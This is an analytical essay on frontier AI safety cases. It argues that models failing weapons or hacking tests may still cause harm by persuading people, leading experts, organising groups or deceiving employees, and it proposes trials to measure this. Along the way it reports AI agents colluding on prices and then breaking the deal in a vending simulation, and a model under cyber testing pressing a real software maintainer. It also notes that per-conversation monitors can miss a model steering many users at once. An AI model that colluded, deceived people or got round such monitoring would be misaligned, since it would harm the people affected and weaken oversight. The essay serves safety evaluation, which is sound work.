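The reply that persuasion is slow enough for the developer to step in is stronger here than it was for the chemist, because she might make a nerve agent in secret, but a campaign to change a whole population's behavior will produce complaints, news reports and changes in official statistics. It works well for vaccination, where intentions changed over months and surveys tracked them.

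The bank run is a counterexample. Regulators closed the bank less than two days after its announcement, far sooner than the month that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow for a fix. Everyone involved could see the run, which made it worse, because depositors who see others withdrawing their money have a stronger reason to withdraw their own. In the electricity study, the authorities would have a few hours to respond, but Raman and colleagues add that an attacker who contacted enough people directly could send the message only minutes before the peak.

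Rwanda shows that people can see a danger for a long time without stopping it. RTLM had been on the air for nine months when the genocide began. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda urged other countries to jam the signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. Most of the killing was over about five weeks after it began.

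A developer is in a better position than those officials, because it can switch off a model on its own servers without anyone's permission. But switching off the model would not bring back money that depositors had already moved, and switching off RTLM would not have sent home the men its listeners had already recruited in the next village.

The developer would also have to notice the problem in time. If 10,000 users ask one morning whether their savings are safe, each conversation is ordinary, and a monitor that checks each one separately for dangerous content would find nothing wrong. The developer has to look across conversations for signs that the model is steering many people towards the same act at the same time.

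### What to look for in the list of outcomes

Before reading any test results, a reviewer can check whether the safety case's list of unacceptable outcomes includes any harm that many people could do without special skill. A list of weapons, hacking and loss of control may not include one, and the red team would then have had no reason to look for such harms.

The developer may have a good reason to leave out a case. It could argue that a short blackout falls below its threshold for severe harm, or that a specialist product with 5,000 users cannot reach enough people to affect an election or an epidemic. The second argument may fail for banks, where ten customers may hold billions. For a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, the developer should choose at least one harm of each kind and estimate how many people would have to act, how close together in time, and what they would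 need to believe. It can then compare those estimates with the size of the model's audience and with evidence of how much the model changes what people do.

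## Checking what the model adds once a person is willing

Most harms listed in a typical safety case require skill, and for those a developer can measure how much its model helps someone who has already decided to try. The usual method is an uplift trial. Some participants get an AI model, others get only the internet, and researchers compare how many in each group succeed at a task.

Everyone in an uplift trial has signed up to do the task, so in N × a × s, the trial measures the model's effect on s (the chance of success) but not on a (the chance of an attempt). A low result supports the help premise of the reduction argument but does not test the willingness premise.

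The two effects also multiply. If a model makes attempts ten times as common and each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the danger is 14 times as high, but the trial would measure only the 1.4-fold increase in success.

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers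 switched off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

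Other measures were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but it just missed statistical significance. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

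In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so the models made no visible difference to how long people kept trying. But the organisers paid participants by the hour, and nobody had instructed the models to keep them participating.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into virologists in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate that.

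### Why the novices gained so little

The result surprised people because models had done so well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports in a post about the trial that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that the novices lacked practical skill that no text could give them. If so, the result should stay reassuring for some time, because better models would still produce text.

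A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks weakens that explanation. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting bench work. Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered anything, 56 were originally counted as having ordered correctly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong items. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

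That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started with the right materials. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, wrong advice from the models seems to explain part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A developer who cites the 2025 trial for a 2026 model is relying partly on errors that its model may not make.

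Those errors also matter less to an expert, who can often tell when the advice is wrong.

When the work is entirely on a computer, novices gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with models. Novices with models beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts also took. Models made a clear difference on all but one of the eight sets of tasks, and for that one the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the benefit on that task would have come from finding the right source.

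### From planning on paper to teams of experts

Researchers studied attack planning before they studied laboratory work, because planning on paper is cheaper and safer to test. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of experts play malicious groups planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a model as well. RAND, which published the study, said the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. The study had only 15 teams, and Walsh (2024) argued that it and another early study were more useful as guides to future research than as definitive findings.

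In the same month, OpenAI published a planning trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It found no statistically significant effect either, but accuracy scores rose by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. If that difference is real, a trial with novices underestimates what a model adds for an expert.

More recent results support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's trial for the April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with AI models and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, limited for people who could not already make weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts.

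Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The card concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged it to be just short of the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic based that judgement partly on three exercises with people.

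In one study, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI models to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs had 16 hours. Every pair had the model, so there was no control group and the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

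In another, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic doesn't describe any comparison teams that worked without the model.

The remaining exercise is the closest to the case of the persuaded chemist. Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet, each independently. The group with the model did significantly better, and the chemists rated the model's help as moderate, enough to replace some expertise they lacked. But they were planning new chemical agents on paper, and the model could not solve some of the problems. The exercise does not show how much the model would help a chemist make a known agent that she could probably make without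 it.

All these groups are small. In an independent review of Anthropic's decision on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. No published trial has yet given experts a current model and measured what they achieve in a physical laboratory. The earlier hands-on trials that Hong and colleagues cite had ten or fewer participants. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had no laboratory experience.

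### What the organisers decide for the participants

Hong and colleagues chose the tasks, provided the laboratory and listed the available materials. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not get help from other people. These choices were sensible for measuring whether a model can teach a novice, but they prevented the model from choosing the target, planning the whole project or introducing the participant to someone with the missing skill.

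A model could do all of those things for a persuaded person while failing a chemistry test. A chemist may know how to make a compound but not where to use it or how to avoid attracting attention. Anthropic's expert testers found that Mythos 5 was good at this kind of practical planning, "covering blind spots a scientific expert would miss". Mythos 5 is also strong at chemistry, so this finding does not prove that a model can have one ability without the other. But it does show that some of the help a model gives an expert is outside her field, and a chemistry test would not measure that help.

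Risk ratios can mislead when the participants are experts. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 5% to 7.1% and experts' chance from 40% to 52%. The ratio is higher for novices (1.42 against 1.3), but the model adds about two successes per hundred attempts for novices and twelve for experts. A developer should therefore report the difference as well as the ratio, and report it for the people the model could realistically persuade.

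### Whether a model would lead well

In nearly all of these trials, a person directed the work and chose when to consult the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never showed a model a photograph of their work. A model directing them could have prompted them for a photograph every day.

Putting the model in charge might give better results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often answered questions better than novices with access to the same models, and that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

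But the questions had fixed answers, and leading a project requires decisions that don't have them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice could score badly. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever approach the user proposed, and it carried out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them.

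These weaknesses support the reduction argument for a novice who simply follows instructions, but they are less reassuring when the persuaded person is an expert. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge, and an expert could supply those hints.

A person and a model can also share the decisions. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which people chose the goal and the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and an automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 of them. The cost of making a protein fell to 40% below the previous record, although the people also improved the materials. A trial should therefore specify which decisions the model makes.

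### A trial in which the model leads

The task should be harmless but as open-ended as the dangerous one. Each team could get a one-sentence goal, a budget and access to a laboratory, and would have to work out the steps for itself. It should also be free to contact outside specialists, because an introduction may be the most useful thing the model provides. Four kinds of team would separate the effects:

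- **Internet teams** choose their own leader and have no AI.
- **Assisted teams** choose their own leader, who can consult the model.
- **Model-led teams** take their plan and daily instructions from the model.
- **Filtered teams** also take instructions from the model, but a filter removes its technical answers.

Comparing assisted teams with internet teams gives the ordinary measure of uplift. Comparing model-led teams with assisted teams shows what the model adds by leading. The comparison between filtered and internet teams matters most for the reduction argument. The filter makes the model behave like one that fails the developer's technical tests, so any advantage the filtered teams have must come from help those tests don't cover.

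Safety staff would need the power to overrule the model, which would give the model-led teams some human help that a persuaded person would not have. The organisers can reduce this problem by allowing vetoes only for safety reasons and recording each one.

#### Who takes part

Novices are easy to recruit, but so few succeed that the trial needs a great many of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

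7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. Detecting a doubling from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues saw would take about 320 novices in each group, four times as many as they had.

Experts are harder to find and cost more, but they succeed more often. If 40% of internet teams succeeded, about 95 teams in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. Four groups of three-person teams would then require 1,140 people. If they worked the same hours as the Boston novices, the trial would take about 178,000 hours of laboratory time, up from about 24,000 in the original.

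No developer is likely to pay for that. A smaller trial could keep only the internet and filtered teams and score how far each team gets, which is more informative than recording a pass or fail. It could also test individual experts instead of teams, but the results would not cover groups. If a developer can afford only one kind of participant, experts are the better choice, because a result for novices does not cover experts.

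#### How long it runs

Eight weeks is short compared with the year or more a committed person might spend. A longer trial would show whether the model keeps people working after a failure, but more participants would drop out, and the model might be out of date before the results appeared. The Boston trial, for example, finished in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026.

Dividing the project into stages and testing them all at the same time would be quicker. But Anthropic found Mythos 5 bad at seeing how errors build up over a long programme, and a divided trial would hide that weakness and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is a safe error for a developer who wants to rely on the reduction argument. If filtered teams gain nothing even then, the result is more convincing, provided that the trial also tests whether the model keeps people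 from giving up.

#### What the comparison group has

Who leads the internet teams greatly affects the result. The model may seem to add nothing if an experienced laboratory manager leads them, but would look very useful if they were strangers with no leader. Letting the teams choose their own leader is a fair compromise, since people persuaded by a chatbot would probably have no manager. Adding a group with a professional leader would show how the model compares with a capable human organiser, but would require another full set of teams.

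The internet teams are also as willing as the others, which is right for measuring how much the model helps. Measuring the whole persuasion route would require comparing against people the model had never approached, nearly all of whom would make no attempt.

#### Which result would support the reduction argument

The developer should decide in advance how much uplift its safety case can tolerate, then show that the upper end of the trial's interval is below that limit. The Boston trial shows why failing to find a significant difference is not enough. Forecasters in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute made a start on setting such limits. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Boston trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of the original trial's interval, 2.62, is well below five, but that limit is for novices.

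Suppose a developer could tolerate a rise of ten percentage points in experts' success rate. With 95 teams in each group and a success rate of 40% in both, the interval would still extend to about 14 points, so the trial would not support the claim. The developer would need about 185 teams in each group to bring the upper end down to ten points, even if both groups did equally well.

If the model-led teams did worse than the internet teams, the result would show that the model is a poor leader. It would not rule out harm from a persuaded chemist, who could ignore the model's instructions and rely on her own training.

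## Checking whether strategy and coordination have been tested

An organiser can be dangerous without being able to do any group member's job. Asahara could not have made sarin, but he raised the money, gave the orders and decided who worked on what. A model might bring together a chemist, a driver and someone with a key to a building, none of whom could carry out an attack alone. A test of the model's chemistry would not measure its ability to organise them.

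Strategy here means choosing the intermediate goals that lead to a final one. Coordination means dividing work among people, ordering it in time and keeping it going when plans fail. Both sound vague, but a developer can test them as six narrower abilities:

- setting intermediate goals
- assigning people to jobs that suit them
- ordering the work so that nobody is waiting for something that nobody has started
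- keeping secrets from outsiders, and from members who do not need to know
- replacing people who leave
- revising the plan after a failure

### The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, lists nine dangerous capabilities. Persuasion, political strategy and long-horizon planning are separate entries, alongside hacking and weapons. Political strategy is the "social modelling and planning" an actor needs to gain and use influence among many actors. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to unexpected obstacles or opponents.

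Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities. They added that a user, another AI system or hired people could sometimes supply one that the model lacks. This is nearly a direct objection to the reduction argument, because a model that can get others to do the chemistry may be dangerous even if it fails every chemistry test. They did not develop the point, though, and none of the nine entries is about directing people. The persuasion entry comes closest, since it includes getting people to do things they would not otherwise do, but getting eight people to act in the right order is much harder than getting one person to act once.

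The website TakeOverBench matches the capabilities on this list to public benchmarks. For political strategy it uses ForecastBench, in which models predict future events, and for long-horizon planning it uses METR's time horizons. For persuasion it uses MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret word. None of these tests whether a model can direct people. Forecasting is a reasonable stand-in for some of political strategy, and the 2023 paper suggested it, but it doesn't test whether a model can, for example, organise a strike.

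### Planning in the frameworks and system cards

Google treats planning as an input to its other assessments. Its framework calls agency, tool use and reasoning "cross-cutting capabilities" that any risk assessment will have to evaluate, and sets no separate critical level for them. This makes sense when the model does the harmful task itself, since better planning also makes it better at tasks such as hacking. But it means planning counts only if it contributes to a harm Google has already listed. Google sets each critical level by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and asking what abilities a model would need for each one. If it doesn't list a path in which the model organises people, it won't consider the abilities that path requires.

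One of Google's thresholds does mention a team. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who are improving AI, which would mean replacing the team rather than leading it.

OpenAI's nearest category, Long-range Autonomy, concerns attacks the model carries out itself. The Critical cybersecurity rating on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra can also involve strategy, but against computers.

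Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had poor strategic judgement, which is somewhat reassuring. But in the planning exercises described in the system cards for that model and Claude Mythos Preview, the experts decided when to consult the model. A written plan also can't show whether the model would notice that someone carrying it out had stopped working.

So the best evidence on most of the six abilities comes from outside the frameworks and cards:

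| Ability | Nearest public evidence | Does the model direct people? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting intermediate goals | Simulated vending businesses | No |
| Assigning people | A real shop and a real café with AI managers | Yes, two or three at each |
| Ordering work | Long software tasks, opening the café | In the café only |
| Keeping secrets | A few incidents at the shop | Yes, but nobody designed a test |
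| Replacing people who leave | First hires at the shop and café | Yes, but not mid-project |
| Revising after failure | Simulated businesses, staffing at the shop | At the shop only |

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR gives models and skilled people the same tasks and times the people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model can't finish a 16-hour task without some planning, so TakeOverBench's use of this measure makes some sense.

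But the tasks are mostly software work that the model does alone, so they don't involve people who lie about their progress, resign or go to the police. An organiser's work may also consist of hundreds of five-minute decisions spread over several months, and the hard part is acting in July on what people agreed in April. A model with a one-hour horizon might do this better than a model with a 16-hour horizon if it kept good notes.

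A 50% success rate is also a bigger limitation in a plot than in coding, because a model can usually retry a failed coding task, but approaching one wrong person may end the plot.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, built a simulation that lasts much longer than METR's tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is the average of five runs. This is a fair test of setting intermediate goals and revising plans, but the business has no staff to coordinate.

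In a competitive version of the simulation in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Proposing a pact and then breaking it is a strategy that a human plotter might also use, but the other parties here were models. Large groups of AI agents also coordinated with one another in 2026, but coordinating people is a different test because people get bored, frightened and underpaid.

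### An office shop with an AI chief executive

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, which they called Claudius, lost money at first. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), they gave it newer models and better tools, and put an AI "chief executive" above it. After that, the shop rarely had a losing week.

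Procedures helped more than the chief executive, which was probably not the reason for the improvement. The team made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and gave another agent the job of designing merchandise. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

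The success of the procedures makes it harder for a developer to claim that its model can't organise. A user can write a checklist in an afternoon, so a test without one may underestimate what the model could do. Testers would need to give the model the best procedures they can devise, for the same reason that they fine-tune it before a chemistry test.

Claudius was also very easy to fool, so the police would have little trouble infiltrating a conspiracy it ran. Someone convinced it, without evidence, that a member of staff had won an election to be chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. When another person reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to recruit them as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

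### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of real employees. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and hire workers (The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026)). Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend, then changed the rota after talking to them.

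A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona turned the lease into a task list ordered by priority, with registration, approvals and the deposit deadline among the critical items. Mona then advertised for baristas. About 30 people applied for one job, some with doctorates, and Mona chose a man who had made coffee for four years (Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026)). Asahara made a worse choice when he put a man who had studied viruses in charge of growing bacteria. Choosing a barista is much easier than choosing a microbiologist, but Mona's choice shows a model favoring practical experience over academic degrees.

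Both agents were much worse at managing people after hiring them. Over four months, Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries" (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*). One employee reported having to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel, which suggests it may be bad at keeping secrets.

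In August Luna became the first AI manager known to have dismissed someone, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Andon Labs first had to tell Luna to look up the attendance policy it had written (Stan 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals (TechFeed). Even then it recommended a formal warning, and agreed to the dismissal only after more prompting from a human manager (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… misanthropic*). Stan reports that Luna had already given the worker months of warnings and extra training, but LobsterBlog writes that the agents forgave every late arrival without a warning.

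Neither business has done well. The café started with 300,000 kronor and had 18,486 left less than three months later. Entrepreneur reports that the shop lost $62,000, but Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that it had $61,200 left, so someone may have confused the loss with the balance. A visitor to the shop in September found no customers (Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026)).

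### How reassuring the bad management is

A defender of the reduction argument can fairly cite this evidence, since a model that can't get a shop assistant to arrive on time seems unlikely to hold a conspiracy together. Andon Labs had reached a similar view a year earlier. Its *Safety Report August 2025* found that the lab's agents used tools well and handled small tasks but were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves.

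This is limited evidence, because profit is a poor measure of how well a model could organise people who already believe in something. Luna's staff had ordinary jobs with guaranteed pay from Andon Labs (Fortune (2026)), and for months they risked little by being late. Committed volunteers might arrive on time without any discipline, but they could also order their manager around. Aum's leadership was chaotic, and the sect still made sarin.

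The leniency may also be a habit from training rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a user could remove some of the problem with different instructions or a little fine-tuning, and an inability claim has to hold after both.

Some people would also accept a model as their manager. Researchers at HKUST (2025) found that people can trust an AI manager about as much as a human one for routine coordination, such as arranging deliveries, although they still tend to prefer a human. A plot involves plenty of routine coordination, but a frightened member would want more from a leader.

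The source of the evidence also matters. Andon Labs' founders say they run the shop because there is "a lack of measuring A.I." (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026)). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. Most of the results are unflattering to the agents, which makes them easier to believe, but they come from only two small businesses.

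Agents have also organised people outside a business. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, arranged a story reading in a San Francisco park. A human volunteer hosted it, and about two dozen people came. The result is modest, but the guests were not employees and chose to attend.

### Whether technical tests would reveal a good organiser

The defender may answer that no separate test is needed, because planning is a general ability. To organise twenty people, a model has to break a problem into parts, keep track of them and recover from mistakes. The same skills should raise its scores on hacking and chemistry tests, so a model that fails those tests is probably a poor organiser too.

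This may well be true of today's general models. They seem to be better at technical work than at managing people, and CSIS suggests this is because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A developer can find out in seconds whether a program runs, but it takes months to find out whether a manager kept a team together. If technical skill keeps developing first, the technical tests will give the warning the defender needs.

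Newer models are not always better at running a business. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that the model did much worse on Vending-Bench than the older Claude Opus 4.7. But Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 more aligned than earlier versions, and it may have earned less because it was less willing to use dishonest tactics. A business score depends on both ability and willingness, but a safety case needs evidence about ability.

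An older system shows more clearly that an AI can have one kind of skill without the other. In 2022 researchers at Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises they can break and then all move at once. Over 40 online games against people, it finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Its language model was tiny by today's standards and would have been useless at chemistry. However, a separate planning program chose Cicero's moves, and the system had learned from tens of thousands of human games with fixed rules. Cicero is therefore better evidence that someone could build a specialised organiser than that a general model would become one by accident.

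A likelier counterexample is a general model whose developer has deliberately limited its knowledge of chemistry, for example by leaving papers on weapons out of the training data. The model will fail the chemistry tests but keep most of its ability to plan. Leaving the papers out makes the model safer in one respect, but it also makes the chemistry score useless as a sign of how well the model can organise.

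### What would confirm the reply

If planning is a general ability, technical and organisational scores should rise and fall together across models. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. TakeOverBench can't provide it because it lists only the best score on each benchmark, often from different models.

Suppose a developer gives ten models both kinds of test and finds a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a model that is one standard deviation below average on the technical tests has only about a 2% chance of being above average at organising. That would be good support for the reply. But with ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, and at 0.62 the chance is about 21%, which I wouldn't accept in a safety case.

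The choice of models matters as much as the number. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so a mixture of old and new ones could show a high correlation even if the two abilities had little to do with each other. The developer should compare models of similar age and size. If its own model was trained on filtered data, it should include some models whose data was filtered in the same way. It would also need to decide how good a model has to be at organising before the model is dangerous, since "above average" does not specify a threshold.

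### A test with people who can leave

Testing organising directly may be simpler. A developer could give the model a month to put on a surprise concert with twenty paid volunteers. The volunteers would know that an AI is in charge, and they could quit whenever they liked. In the second week, the testers would withdraw two volunteers without telling the model, and in the third they would cancel the venue. Throughout, one volunteer would try to find out what the others were doing and tell the guests.

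The testers can then score each of the six abilities. They would record how soon the model noticed the missing people, whether it gave their work to someone suitable, how it changed the plan and whether the guests were surprised. Other groups would do the same job with a leader they chose themselves. The developer would need several groups of each kind, because one good or bad volunteer could decide the result. The test needs no laboratory, so it would cost far less than a biology trial of the same size.

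A concert is much easier to organise than an attack, because nobody involved risks prison or has a strong reason to inform on the others. So if a model fails to organise a concert even with good procedures and fine-tuning, the developer has reasonable evidence that it could not run a conspiracy, though success would not show that it could.

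## Checking the human steps in cyber and physical intrusion

The reduction argument looks strongest in cybersecurity, because security experts already treat deceiving people as part of breaking in, as OpenAI does in its definition of Long-range Autonomy. A developer that has tested whether its model can carry out a whole intrusion seems to have tested deception too. If a developer can still claim that its model is unable to hack, that claim covers deception only if the tests included someone to deceive.

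### What the published template tests

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by researchers at GovAI and AISI, describes each cyber risk as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. One of the methods is spear phishing, which means using personal information about someone to manipulate them into revealing something sensitive. A developer using this template therefore has to consider social engineering as a form of cyberattack.

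The worked example covers a different method, in which someone with a little technical training uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model usually has to find a random string hidden in a computer system. These are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or doesn't, but they don't include any people for the model to deceive.

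A developer could add a second branch for phishing, and the template's rule suggests testing it first. Developers are supposed to test at least the "easiest" risks, on the grounds that a model without the least sophisticated abilities is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. For many attackers, writing a convincing message is probably easier than finding a flaw in a power company's software.

The template also defines uplift in a way that could miss phishing. A model gives uplift if it raises an attacker to a higher tier, and the tiers depend on expertise and budget. A skilled criminal who used a model to send 10,000 personalized phishing messages a day instead of 50 might stay in the same tier. The template leaves larger and more frequent attacks for later research. Its lowest tier includes a disgruntled worker with no technical training, but doesn't account for the password he may already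 have.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked for doubts that could undermine this template. They expanded the branch on novel attacks, which doesn't cover phishing because phishing is already familiar. Their checklist has reminders for developers to consider insiders and to include a threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, but it has no entry for deceiving staff, a common topic in security.

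Barrett and colleagues' way of calculating confidence also gives developers a reason to leave phishing out. In one version, the developer multiplies together its confidence in each part of the argument. For a safety case fragment with seven parts, it needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If it then adds a claim about phishing in which it has 90% confidence, the total falls to about 86%, even though the safety case is more complete. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough cases tend to score lower under this method, so a reviewer shouldn't use this number to compare two safety cases without checking what each omits.

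### Who is inside a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the model must steal data from a protected company database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the main parts of the 32-step attack: reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines, reverse engineering and establishing further access. These all seem technical, and the description includes no staff for the model to contact.

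Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". The finding therefore doesn't cover gaining that access, the step where attackers most often use phishing.

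This design helps the reduction argument because a model that starts inside the network already has what a successful phishing email would have given it. If the model still fails, the developer can reasonably say that fooling one employee wouldn't have been enough.

But employees can also help an attacker after the first step. An administrator might reset a password, approve a login or send the file, and any of these could replace several technical steps. On a cyber range with no staff, the model can't try to get this help.

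Researchers are making ranges more realistic, mostly by improving the defences. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) describes plans for varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools when AISI tested GPT-5.5. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds defenders, but they are AI agents protecting the machines.

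*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes simulated users in some of its 134 runs. These users create ordinary network activity so that the researchers can see whether it affects the defending software. A natural next step would be to have them read email and sometimes act unsafely, though the developer would have to show that they fall for the same tricks as real employees.

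In August 2026 AISI reported that a model under test had pressed a real software maintainer, who refused. So a model may try to involve people even when the testers haven't provided any.

### How a deceived employee changes the odds

An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose an attack has five technical steps, and the model has a 30% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all five is

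0.3^5 = 0.24%

Now suppose that a deceived employee can replace two of the steps, perhaps by giving the model a password that it would otherwise have to steal and crack. If this works half the time, the chance becomes

0.3^3 × 0.5 = 1.35%

That is more than five times as high. The model's scores on the technical tests would be exactly the same in both cases.

A 50% success rate is generous for a single message, but an attacker can send many. If each recipient has a 2% chance of complying and they all decide independently, the chance that at least one of 200 complies is

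1 − 0.98^200 = 98%

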